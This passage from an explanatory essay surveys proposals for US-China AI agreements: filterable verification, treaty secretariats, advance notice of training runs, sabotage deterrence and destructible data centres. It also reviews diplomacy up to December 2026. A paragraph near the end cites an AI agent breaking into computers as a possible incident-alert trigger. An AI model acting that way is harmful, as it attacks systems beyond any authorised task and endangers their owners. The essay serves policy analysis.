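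Daley's answer is "filterability". Monitoring equipment should separate proof of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise to ignore the rest wouldn't be enough. For example, chips could produce a cryptographic record showing that a run stayed under the limit without revealing how the run worked. He says it is conjecture whether such a system could withstand a hostile state.

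How much a report reveals depends partly on its detail. A weekly yes-or-no answer gives a rival 52 facts a year, while hourly readings from 10,000 chips give it almost 88 million. But even brief reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments if a rival combined them with satellite images and hiring records. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI, which is a good reason to set a date for deleting them.

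Filtering also makes it harder for an agreement to catch surprises. If the equipment reports only whether a run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors won't learn that the run used a strange new method. Similarly, a yes-or-no answer to the wrong question wouldn't have revealed the electromagnets Iraq used to enrich uranium. Under Daley's design, a jointly run secretariat would receive the narrow reports and could ask for closer access if it had evidence of a violation. To catch surprises, the drafters would also have to let the secretariat investigate results that merely seem odd.

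### Provisions for surprise

In the MIRI draft, a technical body would maintain the whitelist, authorise AI development and help revise the definition of dangerous activities. Its staff would need to investigate new methods themselves, much as the Acheson–Lilienthal authority would have studied atomic explosives. They could discover something dangerous through this research, so the body would need tight security and might have to keep its experiments small.

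An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. Scher and colleagues think a small council could change the rules quickly, but a council of two could do so only when both countries agree, because it has no way to break a tie.

Governments that won't accept a cap might still accept a duty to give notice. In Daley's example, each country declares any training run above a certain size in advance and lets the other monitor it, but may train whatever it likes. This would give the other side more time to prepare for a breakthrough, though it wouldn't prevent one.

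A rival notified of a large training run knows when to pay attention but not what to look for. Drafters could also require notice of new kinds of AI, defined by how they would affect the agreement. A system might qualify if it keeps learning after it has been tested, or if it matches a known model's performance using a tenth of the compute. Both conditions are easier to recognise than whether a system is "dangerous", though a developer would still have to report them honestly or face inspectors able to check.

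Countries should also keep up defensive research, which matters most when a rival can make a breakthrough without restricted compute. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can replace a halt. They think biological weapons may always be cheaper to use than to defend against, and that hackers with AI might attack before defenders finish securing vital systems. But countries can pursue both a halt and defence, since a navy can build better decoys, and a government can prepare spare codes and separate its command channels, without training a new AI model. Defence that needs forbidden AI is a harder case, because countries could use an exemption for it to hide cheating.

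Finally, the parties can agree in advance how to respond to a violation. In the MIRI draft, responses start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could go as far as disrupting a project to build superintelligence. The draft also commits countries to a process for resolving disputes, to keep forceful measures to a minimum. These responses suit a banned training run better than an unexpected development that the rules allow. For such a development, the agreement might provide for an emergency meeting and a temporary halt to the new method, which would end after a few months unless both sides extended it. The parties would gain some time without either side getting a permanent veto.

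### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, relies less on rules. They expect countries to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks likely to give its owner dominance, and call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". A country could begin with spying and covert cyber attacks on a training run, and bomb data centres if those failed. The paper recommends that governments explain these steps to each other in advance and build data centres far from cities.

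A saboteur needs to know where an AI project's chips are, but not what the project would invent. The threat of sabotage is therefore more useful against unforeseen weapons than most treaty clauses are. But it does little against a hidden project, and bombing a data centre won't destroy an algorithm that researchers remember or a model that someone has copied elsewhere.

The saboteur also has to recognise a dangerous project, and false alarms could be common. Suppose one project in 50 is dangerous, and spies flag 90% of dangerous projects and 5% of harmless ones. A government that attacked every flagged project would then hit a harmless one about 73% of the time.

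Escalation is the greater danger. When a training run or cooling system fails for ordinary reasons, a nervous government might blame a rival. If a data centre also helps the armed forces track missiles, an attack on it could look like the start of a nuclear first strike. Agreed warnings and a clear list of steps would reduce this risk, but a country that warned its rival might lose its chance to sabotage the project.

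### Data centres built to be destroyed

*AI 2040* treats collapse as a serious possibility. One of its authors estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years, which is equivalent to almost 7% a year at a steady rate.

Collapse would be especially dangerous under Plan A because the plan lets the United States and China keep building data centres. If they went back to racing after several years, they would have far more compute than when they stopped, and AI might advance faster than if they had never signed. So the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its machines there, but each could wreck its own before the other seized them.

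Both countries would then fall back on previously agreed reserves of chips stored elsewhere. These reserves would be small and roughly match the balance between them before the deal. The author who explains this arrangement thinks that data centres further from the rival would be more likely to cause a war over who got them, or to survive and fuel a race.

The idea is ingenious, but it would only partly restore the old balance. Suppose each reserve held a tenth of the chips its owner had before the deal, and published algorithms had become 1.5 times more efficient each year for ten years. The reserve could then do nearly six times as much work as the owner's whole stock did before the deal. Destroying data centres also wouldn't erase any weapon designs that AI had already produced. And Mongolia and Canada would have to agree to host the world's most valuable military targets for the benefit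 of two larger powers.

### Who would win the arguments?

A critic of the AI Futures Project scenario objects that Plan A has detailed arrangements for destruction but none for settling disagreements without it. In the scenario, when American and Chinese regulators disagree about continual learning, the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to a mutual ban. The critic thinks agreements are supposed to limit such bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system does. Otherwise the more powerful country gets its way, whether or not it is right.

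One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that muddling through with good information would still be an improvement on today. He invited the critic to suggest something better. That is a fair reply, but the gap matters more for unforeseen technologies than for hidden chips. Governments can agree in advance on what counts as a hidden chip, but not on how to classify a method nobody has discovered, so most of what the agreement can offer is a procedure for deciding.

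The critic also thinks a government might use the power to destroy data centres for other purposes. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by triggering the destruction of both sides' data centres. Governments would also find it hard to know when destruction was justified. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but judging whether an advance in AI is dangerous might fall to a panel of experts who disagree.

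China may not want such a deal. The critic estimates that the United States leads in AI by about eight months, and lists many industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, drones and industrial robots. Chinese leaders may not believe that an eight-month lead would decide anything. The AI Futures Project author conceded that this would give China less reason to sign, but said that the United States would have more reason to sign if China caught up. The balance of power could therefore lead either country to want a deal, but perhaps never both at the same time.

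Plan A might also harm people outside the two governments. Inspectors could read most of what passes through AI systems, and the critic sees little to stop either government from dropping the promised privacy protections. The author answered that other plans, apart from a complete halt, would lead to worse surveillance. He said Plan A would still work if AI use were much more private.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

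Actual talks are far from any of these designs. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue, as part of trade talks in the United States. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was to meet by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan for November talks, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

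The channel could become a modest version of the notice provisions described above. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist, told VOA that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report incidents, then a shared threshold for telling each other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether officials held the November talks.

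Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the two sides left this out of their written statements. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In China's account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes promises of more cooperation on AI but no major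 breakthrough.

The Shenzhen understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so even a binding version would not cover most unforeseen technologies. The United States is limiting China's compute, but through export controls that China opposes. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

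Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might notice a dangerous new method early, but the accord doesn't bind China or give Chinese inspectors any access.

International talks on autonomous weapons have also moved slowly and haven't yet become formal negotiations. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 agreement that includes the ban on blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument. When the conference ended on 21 November, countries gave the experts two more years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons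 regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted that governments hadn't agreed to negotiate a treaty.

Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that delegates chose the word "develop" because some countries objected to "negotiate". According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. An AI agreement that needed the same consensus to lower its compute thresholds would quickly fall behind improvements in algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the compute needed for a given model would fall to a ninth in the two years the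 experts now have.
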